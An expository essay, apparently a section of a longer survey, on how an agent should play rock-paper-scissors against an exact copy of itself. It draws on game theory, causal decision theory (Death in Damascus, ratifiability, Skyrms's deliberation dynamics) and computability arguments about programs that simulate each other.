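In rock-paper-scissors, an agent can justify rock by expecting its opponent to play scissors. The opponent might play scissors because it expects paper from the agent, and expect paper because it thinks the agent expects rock. The opponent would play rock if it expected scissors, which the agent would play if it expected paper, which the opponent would play if it expected rock. This leads back to the agent playing rock, so the chain can repeat forever. Bernheim used a cycle of this kind to show that every move in it is rationalizable. Here the cycle contains all three moves, so the regress rules none out. It would rule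 out a fourth move that lost to all the others, since no belief could justify it.

The same kind of reasoning does settle some games. Bernheim considered firms that each decide how much to produce without seeing the others' decisions, where the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total output. A firm with one rival does best to produce half of whatever the rival leaves of the 12. If two identical firms start at 6 and keep adjusting to each other, they move to 3, then 4.5, then 3.75, and approach 4. With three identical firms, each does best to produce 6 minus what each rival produces, so they alternate between 6 and 0 forever. Bernheim found that the equilibrium is the only rationalizable choice for two firms, while with three or more, every output from 0 up to a monopolist's is rationalizable. Two firms reach an answer because each correction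 is half the size of the last, whereas in rock-paper-scissors the corrections never shrink.

An agent can justify playing rock by expecting scissors, but that belief is harder to hold about a copy. An agent that knows it is facing an exact copy can't expect scissors while intending to show rock. If it must believe that its opponent's strategy is the same as its own, it can justify only the even mix, which is the only strategy that is a best response to itself. Strangers can justify any move because they have more room to be wrong about each other.

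### The indifference objection

Even if one third each is the only equilibrium, it requires both players to use exact probabilities that neither has any incentive to use. If an agent is sure that its copy will mix evenly, then rock, paper and scissors all score 0 on average, and so does every mix of them, including one that plays rock nine times in ten. Demski and Garrabrant observe that if one player mixes evenly, the other "loses nothing by doing so", but it would also lose nothing by playing any other strategy.

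Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, traces the difficulty of justifying randomization to ordinary decision theory. If one option is better than another, mixing in the worse one lowers the average payoff, so an agent should randomize only among options it considers equally good. But then it has no need to randomize. Randomizing does not help it choose either, because it must also decide what probability to give each option, so it now has infinitely many equally good options instead of three.

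One reply is that mixing protects the agent from an opponent who can predict it, such as one who knows the agent always plays paper. Zollman cites the professional poker player Annie Duke, who found that whenever she changed her play, her opponent Erik Seidel adapted faster. She adopted a strategy that limited his advantage, and beat him.

As Zollman also points out, this protection works only against an opponent who can't foresee how the die will land, though the opponent may work out that the agent is randomizing. It also answers the objection only if the agent has some reason to fear being predicted. An agent that is certain its opponent will mix evenly has no such reason. Neither does an agent that can only meet a copy running the same program, since the two average a payoff of 0 whatever mix they share.

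Another reply is that nobody needs to randomize. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Brandenburger and Aumann (1995) treat a player's mix as a description of what other people expect that player to do. On this view, each player makes a definite choice, and the probabilities measure the opponent's uncertainty about it. One third each then describes the two players' expectations, so there is no need to explain why anyone would roll a die.

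Brandenburger and Aumann also showed that, with two players, such expectations must form an equilibrium if each player knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects. Suppose the agent expects rock with probability 0.4 and paper and scissors with 0.3 each. Its best response is paper. The opponent knows what the agent expects and that it is rational, so the opponent is sure of paper and will play scissors. The agent can work this out, so it should have been sure of scissors, which contradicts its original expectation. Only expectations of one third each avoid a contradiction. The players do not need an endless series of facts about what each knows about the other's knowledge, even though the game seems to need them.

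The last reply, which goes back to poker, gives each player a definite reason for its move. In a simplified game that Zollman adapts from Richard Bellman and David Blackwell, one player holds a hidden card with a number between 0 and 1, and the other's card lies face up. Each puts in $1, and the first player may bet another $2. If the visible card shows 0.5, the first player should always bet with a higher number and should bluff half the time with a lower one. The player could toss a coin to decide when to bluff, but bluffing whenever the number is below 0.25 works just as well, because the opponent can't see the card and so can't tell the difference.

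John Harsanyi showed that small private differences can replace the die in most games, a result game theorists call purification. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose each player gets a tiny bonus from each move, depending on how much it likes that move that day, and can't see the other's bonuses. If the agent expects its opponent to play each move one third of the time, the three moves are equal apart from the bonuses, so it plays the one it likes best that day. Its favourite is equally likely to be any of the three, so the opponent expects one third each from the agent and chooses in the same way. Each player has a reason for its move, but appears to the other to be mixing evenly.

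Zollman thinks purification explains why players appear to mix but gives them no reason to mix, because it shows that they don't have to. That seems right, but it also makes the objection much weaker, because an agent wants its opponent to be uncertain about its move and has no further interest in being uncertain itself.

Someone who writes rules for others may still have a reason to prefer a mix. Zollman takes this point from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart and illustrates it with a bar that people enjoy only when it isn't crowded. If everyone must follow the same rule, the only equilibrium is for each person to go with a certain probability. A rule that named who should go would be harder to communicate and would seem unfair. Someone writing a program that will run in two identical copies is in the same position, because they can't specify which copy should play rock.

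### When the opponent is an exact copy

None of these replies gives an agent a reason to mix against an exact copy, whose die lands the same way as its own. Zollman concludes that an agent trying to evade a predictor that can see how a coin has landed would be unhappy with the result and "reach for yet another coin". An agent facing its exact copy is in the same position, because as soon as its die comes up rock, paper looks better. This problem doesn't arise if the copy runs the same program but rolls its own die, because after the agent's die comes up rock, the agent still expects each move from the copy with probability one third and has no reason to change.

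Brandenburger and Aumann's reading works for exact copies only until the agent decides. Before that, it may be unsure what the copy will do because it is unsure what it will do itself. Once it has settled on rock, it knows the copy will play rock too. Purification fails for exact copies because they have the same inputs, so a liking for rock can't be private to one of them. Same-program copies can use purification only if their likings come from their separate random bits, which means they are still randomizing.

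Exact copies are not even in a correlated equilibrium, unlike drivers who obey a traffic light. If the agent received the signal "rock" and knew that the copy had received it too, it would gain by playing paper instead. But Nash stated at the outset that his theory assumes each player acts independently. The symmetry argument is a better guide for players that can't.

### When randomizing has a price

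Even for players that can act independently, the equilibrium depends on there being no penalty for randomizing. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass study games in which each player chooses a program to play on its behalf and is penalized for the computation the program uses. Their version of rock-paper-scissors subtracts 1 from a player's score if its program randomizes and nothing if it doesn't, and this game has no equilibrium.

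Whatever the opponent does, a program that randomizes can't score more than the best single move in its mix, so its player would save the charge of 1 by making that move every time. So neither player will randomize. But two programs that don't randomize are playing pure strategies, and one of them can always gain by switching. A charge of a thousandth would have the same effect, because players gain nothing by mixing evenly (the indifference objection), and so any charge at all is enough to stop them.

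Halpern and Pass think the penalty for randomizing is realistic because people find it hard to behave randomly. They add that championship players clearly don't mix evenly, since a player who did couldn't expect to outscore anyone. They acknowledge that their model penalizes players for the computation needed to run a program, but not for working out which program is best. For an agent caught in the regress, working that out takes the most computation.

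If the penalty for a mix is the average penalty of the moves in it, an equilibrium is again sure to exist, given some conditions on how computable the game is. Suppose that showing scissors reduces a player's payoff by 0.3, while rock, paper and rolling dice carry no penalty. In equilibrium, both players show rock with probability 7/30, paper with 13/30 and scissors with 1/3, and every move has an average payoff of −0.1. Scissors is as common as it was without the penalty, but paper is more common and rock less so, which lets scissors win often enough to do as well as the other moves.

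Under Halpern and Pass's original charge, two copies of the same program can benefit from playing in a way that equilibrium theory rules out. Each averages −1 if both mix evenly, but scores 0 if both always show rock. A programmer who had to give both players the same program would therefore do better to have them always show rock, even though either player would switch to paper if it could change its program alone.

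## Models of deliberation: a choice that is evidence against itself

Equilibrium theory picks out the even mix but doesn't describe how an agent could reach it. Philosophers who study decisions by a single agent have treated the regress as a process of deliberation, in which leaning towards one option becomes evidence that another would be better.

### Death in Damascus

The best-known case comes from *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1978), which adapts a much older story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow". The man flees to Aleppo overnight. Death finds him there the next day and explains that he had been surprised to see the man in Damascus, because their appointment was in Aleppo.

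Gibbard and Harper then suppose that the man knows how Death works. Death goes by an appointment book, which he fills in weeks ahead using highly reliable predictions, and a person dies only if the book names the city he is in. The man can't change the entry, but his choice is evidence about which city it names. Suppose the book is right nine times in ten. If he has decided on Aleppo, he should be 90 per cent sure that the book names Aleppo, so Damascus seems to offer a 90 per cent chance of survival and Aleppo only 10. If he changes his mind, the two figures swap, and he has the same reason to change it back.

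In rock-paper-scissors, the copy plays the role of Death's appointment book, since leaning towards a move is evidence that the copy will make it too. The agent cycles through three moves, whereas the man alternates between two cities. Death made his prediction weeks ago, while the copy is still deliberating, but this doesn't matter to a causal reasoner, who can't influence either.

Hare and Hedden (2015), in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions*, use the term Decision Dependence for the idea that what a person ought to do, given her beliefs, sometimes depends on what she believes she will do. A copy's decision is self-reinforcing in the matching game, where two copies score only by choosing the same word, because expecting to say heads is a reason to say heads. In rock-paper-scissors it is self-frustrating, because expecting to play rock is a reason to play something else.

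Decision Dependence has odd results even when deliberation doesn't cycle. Suppose a match on heads gives each copy 10 and a match on tails gives each 1. A causal reasoner that is certain it will choose tails expects its copy to do the same, so tails is worth 1 and heads is worth 0. It should therefore choose tails, and it can stick to that choice, although both copies would get ten times as much from heads.

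### Ratifiable choices

In 1983 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for decisions like these. The agent supposes that it has finally decided on an option, works out what it would then believe, and uses those beliefs to compare the option with the others. The option is ratifiable if none of the others does better. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz assumes that causal reasoners should accept ratifiability as a condition on rational choice, so an act is permissible only if it has the highest expected utility given that the agent has chosen it.

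No pure move passes this test against a copy. If a causal reasoner supposes it has decided on rock, it expects the copy to play rock too, so paper looks better. The same reasoning rules out paper and scissors.

A decision to randomize can be ratifiable. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, cites a 1986 paper by William Harper for the suggestion that the man in Damascus should toss a coin. Suppose Death can't foresee how coins land. If the man decides to toss one, he has no evidence about which city the book names, so he has a one-half chance of surviving whether he goes to Aleppo, stays in Damascus, or follows the coin. No option beats the toss, so the toss is ratifiable. Rolling a die against a same-program copy is ratifiable for the same reason.

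Armendt says the coin is "perhaps" a good idea, but warns against claiming to solve a decision problem by adding an option it did not contain. He cites Paul Weirich's version of the story, in which Death knows whether the man randomizes and, if he does, abandons the appointment book and finds him wherever he is.

### When the copy sees the same coin

The mixed act is ratifiable before the toss, but the agent can start deliberating again once the coin has landed. Suppose the toss selects Aleppo. If Death could not foresee the toss, the man still thinks the two cities are equally dangerous and has no reason to change the plan. If Death did foresee it, Aleppo is the city written in the book, and the man would do better to stay in Damascus. A same-program copy is like the Death who can't foresee the toss. An exact copy, whose coin lands the same way, is like the Death who can, so an agent playing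 against one again keeps finding reasons to switch.

Schwarz finds that the problem can arise while the man is still undecided. He treats indecision as a state of mind that eventually leads to one act or another, apparently by chance. Suppose death is worth −10 and survival 0. If Death can foresee how the indecision will end, a man evenly torn between Aleppo and Damascus is certain to die, so being torn is worth −10 rather than −5, the average of his options. He still doesn't know which city Death is in, so going straight to Aleppo or staying in Damascus seems to be worth −5. Both look better than remaining undecided, but as soon as he decides on one, the other looks better, so no act is ratifiable and no state of indecision is stable.

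In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, exact copies avoid this extra difficulty because a tie is worth 0, which is also the expected value of any move against an opponent equally likely to play all three. An agent evenly undecided among the moves has no reason to prefer one until it learns which move it has ended up with. The difficulty returns if a tie scores −1 for each player. Undecided exact copies are certain to tie, so each scores −1, but each move considered separately seems to be worth 1/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = −1/3.

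Schwarz isn't sure what to say about problems with no stable answer. Perhaps every choice is irrational, or decision theory has nothing to recommend, or it needs a further rule for choosing among unstable options. He is tempted by such a rule in a case where a man must choose a city and dies if Death foresees which one. Death always foresees the outcome if the man dithers, but only 60 per cent of the time if he simply picks. Simply picking therefore gives him a 40 per cent chance of surviving, while dithering means certain death. Whichever city he picks, he will think the other was safer, but he knows he would have thought the same had he picked the other.

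Schwarz also has an example in which the only ratifiable choice looks terrible. A god has predicted whether a man will go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs. If the man goes to Aleppo or Damascus and the god predicted that city, he suffers a mild unpleasantness worth −1. If the god predicted the other one, he suffers nothing. In Homs he will be tortured whatever the god predicted, which is worth −20. But if the god predicted Homs, poison gas will kill everyone in Aleppo and Damascus, which is worth −25. A man who has decided on Homs therefore expects to do worse anywhere else, so he ratifies his choice. Schwarz can imagine defending Homs, but he is also tempted to say that the man should go to one of the other cities and accept the loss of 1. If that is right, an agent may sometimes choose an unratifiable option even when a ratifiable one exists.

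### Changing one's mind gradually

An agent in the loop jumps from one definite move to the next. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, Skyrms (1990) models an agent that changes its mind gradually. Its inclination towards each option is expressed as a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The agent calculates each option's expected payoff and compares it with the status quo, the average of these payoffs weighted by its current inclinations. It then becomes more inclined towards options that beat the status quo, and repeats the calculation with its new inclinations.

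*Models of Strategic Reasoning* (Pacuit 2012) gives Skyrms's reason why the agent shouldn't just take whichever option currently looks best. If the agent thinks its deliberation is producing relevant information that might change its decision, it would be incoherent to stop, at least when further thinking has no downside.

In a game, each player also has to keep track of how the other's inclinations change. Skyrms's players do this by working through each other's calculations, which he calls updating by emulation. Two copies that start with the same inclinations have no extra work to do, because each one's calculation is also the other's. An agent with an inclination of 0.6 towards rock expects its copy to play rock with probability 0.6.

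One of Skyrms's rules comes from Nash's proof, described in the previous section, with the addition of a brake. An option's covetability is the amount by which its payoff exceeds the status quo, or 0 if it doesn't. If *p* is the present inclination towards an option, *c* is its covetability and *C* is the sum of all the covetabilities, the new inclination is

*p*′ = (*kp* + *c*) / (*k* + *C*)

The number *k* is the "index of caution", and the higher it is, the more slowly the agent moves.

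Suppose an agent and its copy both start with inclinations of 0.6 for rock, 0.3 for paper and 0.1 for scissors. Rock is worth 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, paper 0.6 − 0.1 = +0.5 and scissors 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. The status quo is worth 0, as it always is when both players have the same mix, so only paper has any covetability. With *k* = 1, the denominator is 1.5, and the new inclinations are 0.6/1.5 = 0.40 for rock, 0.8/1.5 = 0.53 for paper and 0.1/1.5 = 0.07 for scissors. The table continues the calculation.

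| Steps taken | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 15 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 18 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

The inclinations approach a loop that takes nine steps. Every three steps, almost the same numbers reappear, each shifted to the next option, so the agent favours rock after nine steps, paper after twelve and scissors after fifteen. An agent that starts from the same point but jumps to the best reply at each step goes to paper, then scissors, then rock, and repeats those three forever.

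So with *k* = 1 neither procedure settles, though the gradual one stays closer to one third each. A larger *k* makes the agent more cautious and keeps it closer still. With *k* = 10, the first step takes the agent only to 0.57, 0.33 and 0.10, and it ends up circling with every inclination within about 0.02 of one third. *Deliberation Dynamics* (wo 2008) provides an online simulator for Skyrms's model and advises increasing *k* if the inclinations don't reach an equilibrium. In this game that shrinks the loop, but no fixed *k* eliminates it. The agent reaches the even mix only if its steps keep shrinking, or in the idealized case where it changes its mind continuously.

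The same rule handles Death in Damascus much more easily. Suppose survival is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the book is perfectly reliable. A man with an inclination of 0.70 towards Aleppo moves to 0.55, then 0.52, then 0.51, approaching one half. When he leans too far towards Aleppo, Damascus looks better. Damascus is also the option he leans towards too little, so each correction moves him towards the even split. In rock-paper-scissors, the agent with inclinations of 0.6 towards rock, 0.3 towards paper and 0.1 towards scissors leans least towards scissors, but scissors has the worst payoff because it loses to rock. The agent's inclinations therefore shift towards paper, which takes them around the even mix instead of into it. Armendt notes that with more than two options a given rule isn't always guaranteed a stable resting point.

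Skyrms's theoretical results cover rules that "seek the good". Such a rule raises the inclination towards an option only when that option beats the status quo, and raises the total inclination towards the options that do. All these rules have the same fixed points. Pacuit reports that players are at rest exactly when their inclinations form a Nash equilibrium, provided that they share their starting beliefs, follow such rules and update by emulation, and that all of this is common knowledge. For our two copies, the equilibrium is an inclination of one third towards each of rock, paper and scissors.

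Under Skyrms's Darwin rule, which he took from evolutionary game theory, deliberation stays at the even mix if it starts there, but moves away from it from almost any other starting point. The rule multiplies each inclination by the option's expected payoff divided by the status quo, which is the average expected payoff under the current inclinations. Payoffs have to be positive, so suppose a win scores 3, a tie 2 and a loss 1. Inclinations of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 toward rock, paper and scissors then become 0.54, 0.375 and 0.085. The product of the three inclinations is a rough measure of how even the mix is, since it is largest when they are equal. The rule's three multipliers always average 1, so their product is below 1 unless they are all the same, and each step from an uneven mix of all three options makes the mix less even.

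It also leaves an agent that is certain of rock unchanged, because the agent's inclinations towards paper and scissors are 0 and stay 0 whatever they are multiplied by. Nash's rule would make that agent start to consider paper. Pacuit includes a defence of not reconsidering, which is that someone absolutely sure of what they will do has no need to deliberate. A copy could avoid the regress this way, but only if it started out certain for some reason other than deliberation.

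### Acting before deliberation settles

If deliberation can circle indefinitely, it matters whether an agent may act before reaching equilibrium. Armendt sets out two arguments that it may not. In 2008 Frank Arntzenius argued that an ideally rational person would never have the wrong beliefs, so she must always be in equilibrium. He regarded the step-by-step model as a "crutch" that helps us see that an equilibrium exists. This fits rock-paper-scissors quite well, since an agent can calculate the even mix directly and never enter the nine-step loop. In 2012 James Joyce argued that before an agent decides, it should use all the relevant information that is freely available, including information about its own current inclinations. Until those inclinations stop changing, it has something new to take into account.

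Armendt thinks causal decision theory needs neither requirement. At each moment, the agent should favour whichever option looks best given its current beliefs. In the worked example, an agent that has to act at the start should play paper. Two steps later, scissors is worth +0.32 and paper only +0.14, so an agent that has to act then should play scissors. Armendt sees no inconsistency, because the evidence changed in between.

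He uses the same point to answer Andy Egan's well-known 2007 counterexample to causal decision theory. In it, Mary is thinking of shooting her rival. Hitting him would be worth 10 to her, missing −10, and not shooting 0. A brain lesion causes both murder attempts and bad aim. At first Mary doubts that she will shoot, so she thinks she probably lacks the lesion. If she puts her chance of hitting at 80 per cent, shooting is worth 8 − 2 = +6. Egan holds that shooting would still be irrational, since most people who shoot have the lesion and miss, and he concludes that causal decision theory is wrong.

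Armendt replies that Egan takes the advice suited to Mary's early beliefs and applies it to a later decision. Once she is set on shooting, she should suspect that she has the lesion, and a causal reasoner with that suspicion would refrain. But refraining would be evidence that she is healthy, which makes shooting look good again. Egan's confidence that she should refrain comes from following the loop for one step and then stopping without giving a reason. Someone who worked out that paper beats the copy's rock and concluded that paper is the rational move would be making the same mistake.

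The three accounts differ less in practice than in theory. At equilibrium the options are equally good, so the agent has to break a tie, and Armendt thinks that anyone who foresees this may as well skip the deliberation and "just pick". Deliberating takes time, and in less symmetrical problems the equilibrium can be hard to find. Suppose the man in Damascus values survival at 10 and death at 0, and the journey to Aleppo reduces the value of either outcome by 1. His inclination towards Aleppo then has to be 0.45 for the two cities to look equally good, and he is unlikely to find that figure by introspection.

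Picking leaves the agent with regret. If it picks rock against an exact copy, it knows that the copy also picked rock and that paper would have won. Arntzenius counts foreseeable regret against a choice. Armendt and Joyce don't, and Armendt observes that no pure option would be free of it. For exact copies, Armendt and Joyce's position seems more workable, because once an agent knows what it has picked, it can't remain in the evenly balanced state of mind that Arntzenius recommends and can only stop deliberating.

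### Paying for a coin

Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper "Dicing with Death" uses the same story to attack causal decision theory. The man can pay a small fee to let a coin choose for him, and Death can't predict the coin. Tossing it would cut his risk of death from near certainty to one half. But a causal reasoner who is undecided already thinks that each city gives him an even chance of survival, so he sees no benefit in the coin and declines to pay for it. He then dies if Death can foresee how he will break the tie.

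In a post also called *Dicing with death*, Schwarz answers that the result depends on what Death can predict. The table shows average scores, assuming that survival is worth 10 and death 0, and that the causal reasoner stays undecided until something breaks the tie. Harper described such an agent as having "reasoned herself into becoming a chance device".

| Death can predict | Causal reasoner | Evidential reasoner |
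|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal reasoner does better in two of the four cases, and Ahmed's objection concerns only the third row. Even there, Schwarz denies that a causal reasoner would settle into indecision, since anyone torn between the cities would be certain to die and every alternative would look better. Tossing the coin isn't a stable choice either. A man confident that he will toss it thinks Death doesn't know where he will be, so going straight to Aleppo seems just as safe and avoids the fee. Schwarz illustrates this by raising the fee to the loss of both arms. He concludes that no option is permissible under causal decision theory in this case, though he grants that tossing the coin is the best of the unstable options.

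The objection carries over to exact copies if a tie costs 1. Suppose each copy can pay a small fee for a private die. An undecided causal reasoner thinks that any move is worth −1/3 and that the die is worth −1/3 minus the fee, so it doesn't buy the die. Its copy does the same, and they tie, scoring −1 each. An evidential reasoner expects its copy to buy a die if it does, so it will pay up to 2/3 for one. Causal reasoners could reply, following Schwarz, that their indecision isn't stable here, but this reply doesn't improve their score.

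Even those sympathetic to causal decision theory have not settled the matter. Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, defends it against some related cases by supposing that the agent dislikes risk, but calls the right response to pure instability an open problem. *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents problems of this type as fatal to both causal and evidential decision theory and as a reason to adopt functional decision theory.

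### Whether an agent can predict its own choice

Skyrms's model assumes that an agent can assign probabilities to its own options while it is choosing among them. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi denied this, and Levi gave their thesis its usual name, "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) examines two of their arguments.

One argument against assigning probabilities to one's own choices concerns betting. A common way to measure how likely someone thinks an event is involves finding the odds at which they would bet on it. Suppose somebody offers an agent a ticket that costs $6 and pays $10 if the agent plays rock. If the ticket were about tomorrow's weather, buying it would suggest that the agent put the chance at 60 per cent or more. But this agent can buy the ticket, play rock and make a $4 profit. Its willingness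 to buy therefore shows what it would like to do once it had the ticket, not how likely it thought rock was beforehand. If probabilities are defined by betting odds, the agent has none for its own moves.

Spohn and Levi also argued that such probabilities would be useless, because they could play no part in making the choice. Neither argument persuaded Rabinowicz, who thought that even if the thesis were true, it would matter less to game theory than its defenders claimed. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, a tribute for Rabinowicz's sixtieth birthday, Levi disagreed with him on every count.

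The charge of uselessness seems weaker when the opponent is a copy. Hájek opens his contribution with someone who will choose between red and white wine at dinner. How likely she is to choose red has no bearing on whether red is the better choice. But in rock-paper-scissors against a copy, a player's chance of choosing rock is also the copy's chance of choosing rock, so it bears on whether the player should choose paper.

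That same connection causes trouble for one defence of self-prediction. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a reply to Levi's side. According to the reply, it would be absurd to judge an act by how likely one is to do it, but there is no need to ban such probabilities because they never enter the calculation of an act's expected utility. That is true in the wine example, but not when a causal reasoner faces its copy. The reasoner's only evidence about the copy's move is its own inclinations, so they enter the calculation indirectly, and the reply would rule out the worked example above.

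Hájek rejects the thesis more thoroughly. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), he sorts the arguments for it into four groups, concerning agency, vacuity, betting and decision theory. He rebuts the main ones and suggests several theoretical uses for probabilities of one's own options. Vavova, responding to him, describes the disputed idea as a claim about evidence, that it isn't rational to take predictions of one's own behaviour into account while deliberating. This differs from the claim that the deliberator has no such probabilities, since an agent might have them and set them aside. Liu and Price, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2018), think much of the quarrel is about words, or about which model of an agent each side has in mind.

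If Levi and Spohn are right, Skyrms's model can't describe an agent playing its copy. An agent that can't assign a probability to playing rock itself can't assign one to its copy playing rock either, so it can't calculate the expected value of playing paper. But the original regress requires only a supposition. To test whether rock is ratifiable, the agent supposes that it has decided on rock, infers that its copy has too, and sees that paper would win. It can do this without any opinion about how likely it was to decide on rock, so forbidding self-prediction would stop only the gradual version of the regress.

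## Computability proofs: why simulating the copy never finishes

An agent that is a program can run its copy to find out what the copy will play, instead of inferring the move from its own inclinations. The obvious program for doing this has three lines.

1. Run the opponent's program, with this program as its opponent.
2. Wait for the move it returns.
3. Return the move that beats it.

Against a program that always shows rock, the agent finishes at once and wins with paper. Against a copy of itself, it starts by simulating the copy, which starts by simulating the agent, and so on. Each run waits for the one inside it to finish, so none reaches line 3 and neither player ever shows a move.

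The agent in the original loop always has a current answer, although it keeps replacing it, whereas the simulating program never has one because no run in the chain has a starting move to reply to. Supplying a starting move makes the program finish. Suppose each run counts how deeply it is nested, and the tenth simulation returns rock without simulating another copy. The ninth then returns paper, the eighth returns scissors, and so on up to the agent itself, which returns paper. Its copy does the same, so they tie. Each wrongly predicted that the other would play rock, because the copy it simulated had nine levels left and the copy it faced had ten.

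A referee could also assign a move to any program that never finishes. If that move is rock, two simulating copies tie, and either could have won by playing paper. Such a rule works better in the matching game, where copies score by saying the same word. A program for that game can run its opponent and say whatever word the opponent says. Two copies of it never finish, but if the referee counts both as saying "heads", both score. No default move works this well in rock-paper-scissors, because for any pair of definite moves, at least one player could do better by switching.

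### Programs that contain each other's text

Two copies that simulate each other run forever even though each has a full description of the other. To simulate its copy, a program needs the copy's complete text, which is also its own. A text can't contain all of itself plus further instructions, but the second recursion theorem, proved by the logician Stephen Kleene, shows that a program can reconstruct its own text as it runs. The program has two parts, and the first stores the text of the second. The second part writes out the stored text unchanged, which reproduces the second part, and then uses it again to write the line that stores it, which reproduces the first. Programmers call this trick quining. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, cite the theorem to show that two programs can each have the other's source code.

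Comparing two programs' texts is much quicker than running them. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. A rock-paper-scissors version could play rock against any identical program, which is the symmetry argument written as code. Two copies finish immediately, and each can correctly predict that the other will play rock, but neither plays paper, the best response.

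### The general argument

No deterministic program, however clever, can both predict its copy's move correctly and play the move that beats it. If the program always finishes, two copies playing each other make the same move, so a program that correctly predicts rock must itself play rock. But to beat rock it would have to play paper. Predicting paper or scissors leads to the same conflict, because no move beats itself.

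This is a diagonal argument, which applies a procedure to itself and reverses the result. It holds however the program reaches its prediction, so a faster computer or a better algorithm would not help.

The same contradiction arises even when the players aren't copies. Fallenstein and colleagues derive it in matching pennies for two programs with unlimited computing power that know the exact state of the universe when they start deliberating. As with Holmes and Moriarty, if both sides foresee any pair of definite choices, at least one of them will change its choice. In rock-paper-scissors, with the moves numbered as before, if one program shows *a*, the other has to show *a* + 1, and the first then has to show *a* + 2, which is never the same as *a*. So numbering the players, which lets copies succeed in the mismatching game, doesn't help here.

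Each way out gives up one of the argument's assumptions.

| Assumption given up | Example | What happens between two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs finish | Simulate the opponent without limit | Neither shows a move |
| Both predict correctly | Simulate to a fixed depth, then assume rock | They tie, and each prediction is one step behind |
| Both play a best response | Show rock to an identical program | They tie, and either could have won with paper |
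| Both are deterministic | Mix evenly, using independent random bits | Each knows the other's probabilities but not its move |
| Every move loses to another | Change the game to matching words | Both say "heads" and score |

### Predicting a game and playing in it

Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, applied this kind of reasoning to rationality. He objected to theories in which rational players assume that everyone reasons as they do. He compared such a player to a bridge expert who usually loses but explains that he would have won if the others had played correctly. Binmore thought a rational player should be able to exploit bad play, which requires finding out how the opponent reasons.

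Binmore therefore considered players that are Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited time and memory. Before the game, they exchange their Gödel numbers, which encode their complete designs. A universal Turing machine can run any other machine from its description, but Binmore argued, in a passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, that it can't "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". He concluded that perfect rationality is, in this sense, an unattainable ideal.

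A spectator doesn't have this difficulty. If two copies run a program that finishes, anyone watching can run it too and tell a friend both moves. The philosophers Rummens and Cuypers make this distinction between prediction by something inside the universe and prediction from outside it. An outside prediction can't reach the players, so they can't react to it.

A more powerful computer doesn't help the players either. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish. An agent with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine this, could predict any ordinary program, including one that runs forever. But its copy has an oracle too, and, as Fallenstein and colleagues point out, a halting oracle can't in general predict machines that consult one. An oracle that could predict the copy would be subject to the diagonal argument. The agent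 would ask what the copy would show, then show whatever beats it. The copy would do the same, so the oracle's answer would be false. An oracle can avoid this only if it sometimes answers at random.

### The predictor and the avoider

Philosophers had already argued about a one-sided version of the problem. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined a predictor trying to work out which of several options a person will choose. The person is "contrapredictive", meaning that he cares more about surprising the predictor than about the difference between the best and worst options. He also knows everything the predictor knows about him and has time to calculate what follows from it. If that information implied that he would choose a certain option, he would work this out and choose another. So the information implies either a false prediction or none at all.

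The person could also try to surprise the predictor by choosing at random, but with *n* options this would fail one time in *n*. Scriven reckoned that replicating the predictor's calculation removes this risk, so with three options it gains the person a third of the value of a surprise compared with choosing at random. He added that a computer could easily have the same motive. He thought this refuted the idea that determinism makes everything predictable, but not determinism itself, since one could still explain the choice afterwards.

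One objection was that a third party could watch the whole affair and predict it. He replied that the person might want to surprise the third party too. But someone with three options can falsify at most two different predictions.

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that Scriven's proof tacitly assumes the predictor and the other person, whom they called the avoider, can both have enough time to finish calculating. They called this the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to believe it. The predictor's failure is interesting only if he had enough time to finish his calculation, and the avoider also has to finish duplicating it. But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does.

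Suppose simulating another player's calculation always takes one more step than that player has available. If a predictor has 100 steps and an avoider has 50, the predictor finishes and predicts the avoider correctly. If the numbers are reversed, the avoider finishes and escapes. They can't both finish, because each would need more steps than the other. Copies have the same number of steps, so neither finishes simulating the other.

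Lewis and Richardson thought an ambiguity made the premise easy to miss. For any avoider, there could be a predictor with enough calculating power, and for any predictor, there could be an avoider with enough, but it doesn't follow that any pair could both have enough against each other. They also considered an avoider who can calculate for as long as he likes. If he can do that, so can the predictor, and unless the premise is true after all, neither ever stops, which is what happens to two copies of the simulating program. Lewis and Richardson refused to grant that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

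A common first response to Scriven was that the predictor should make a prediction and then reverse it. Lewis and Richardson rejected this because the avoider duplicates the last prediction, however many reversals precede it. The agent has the same problem when it tries to beat its copy by reasoning one level further.

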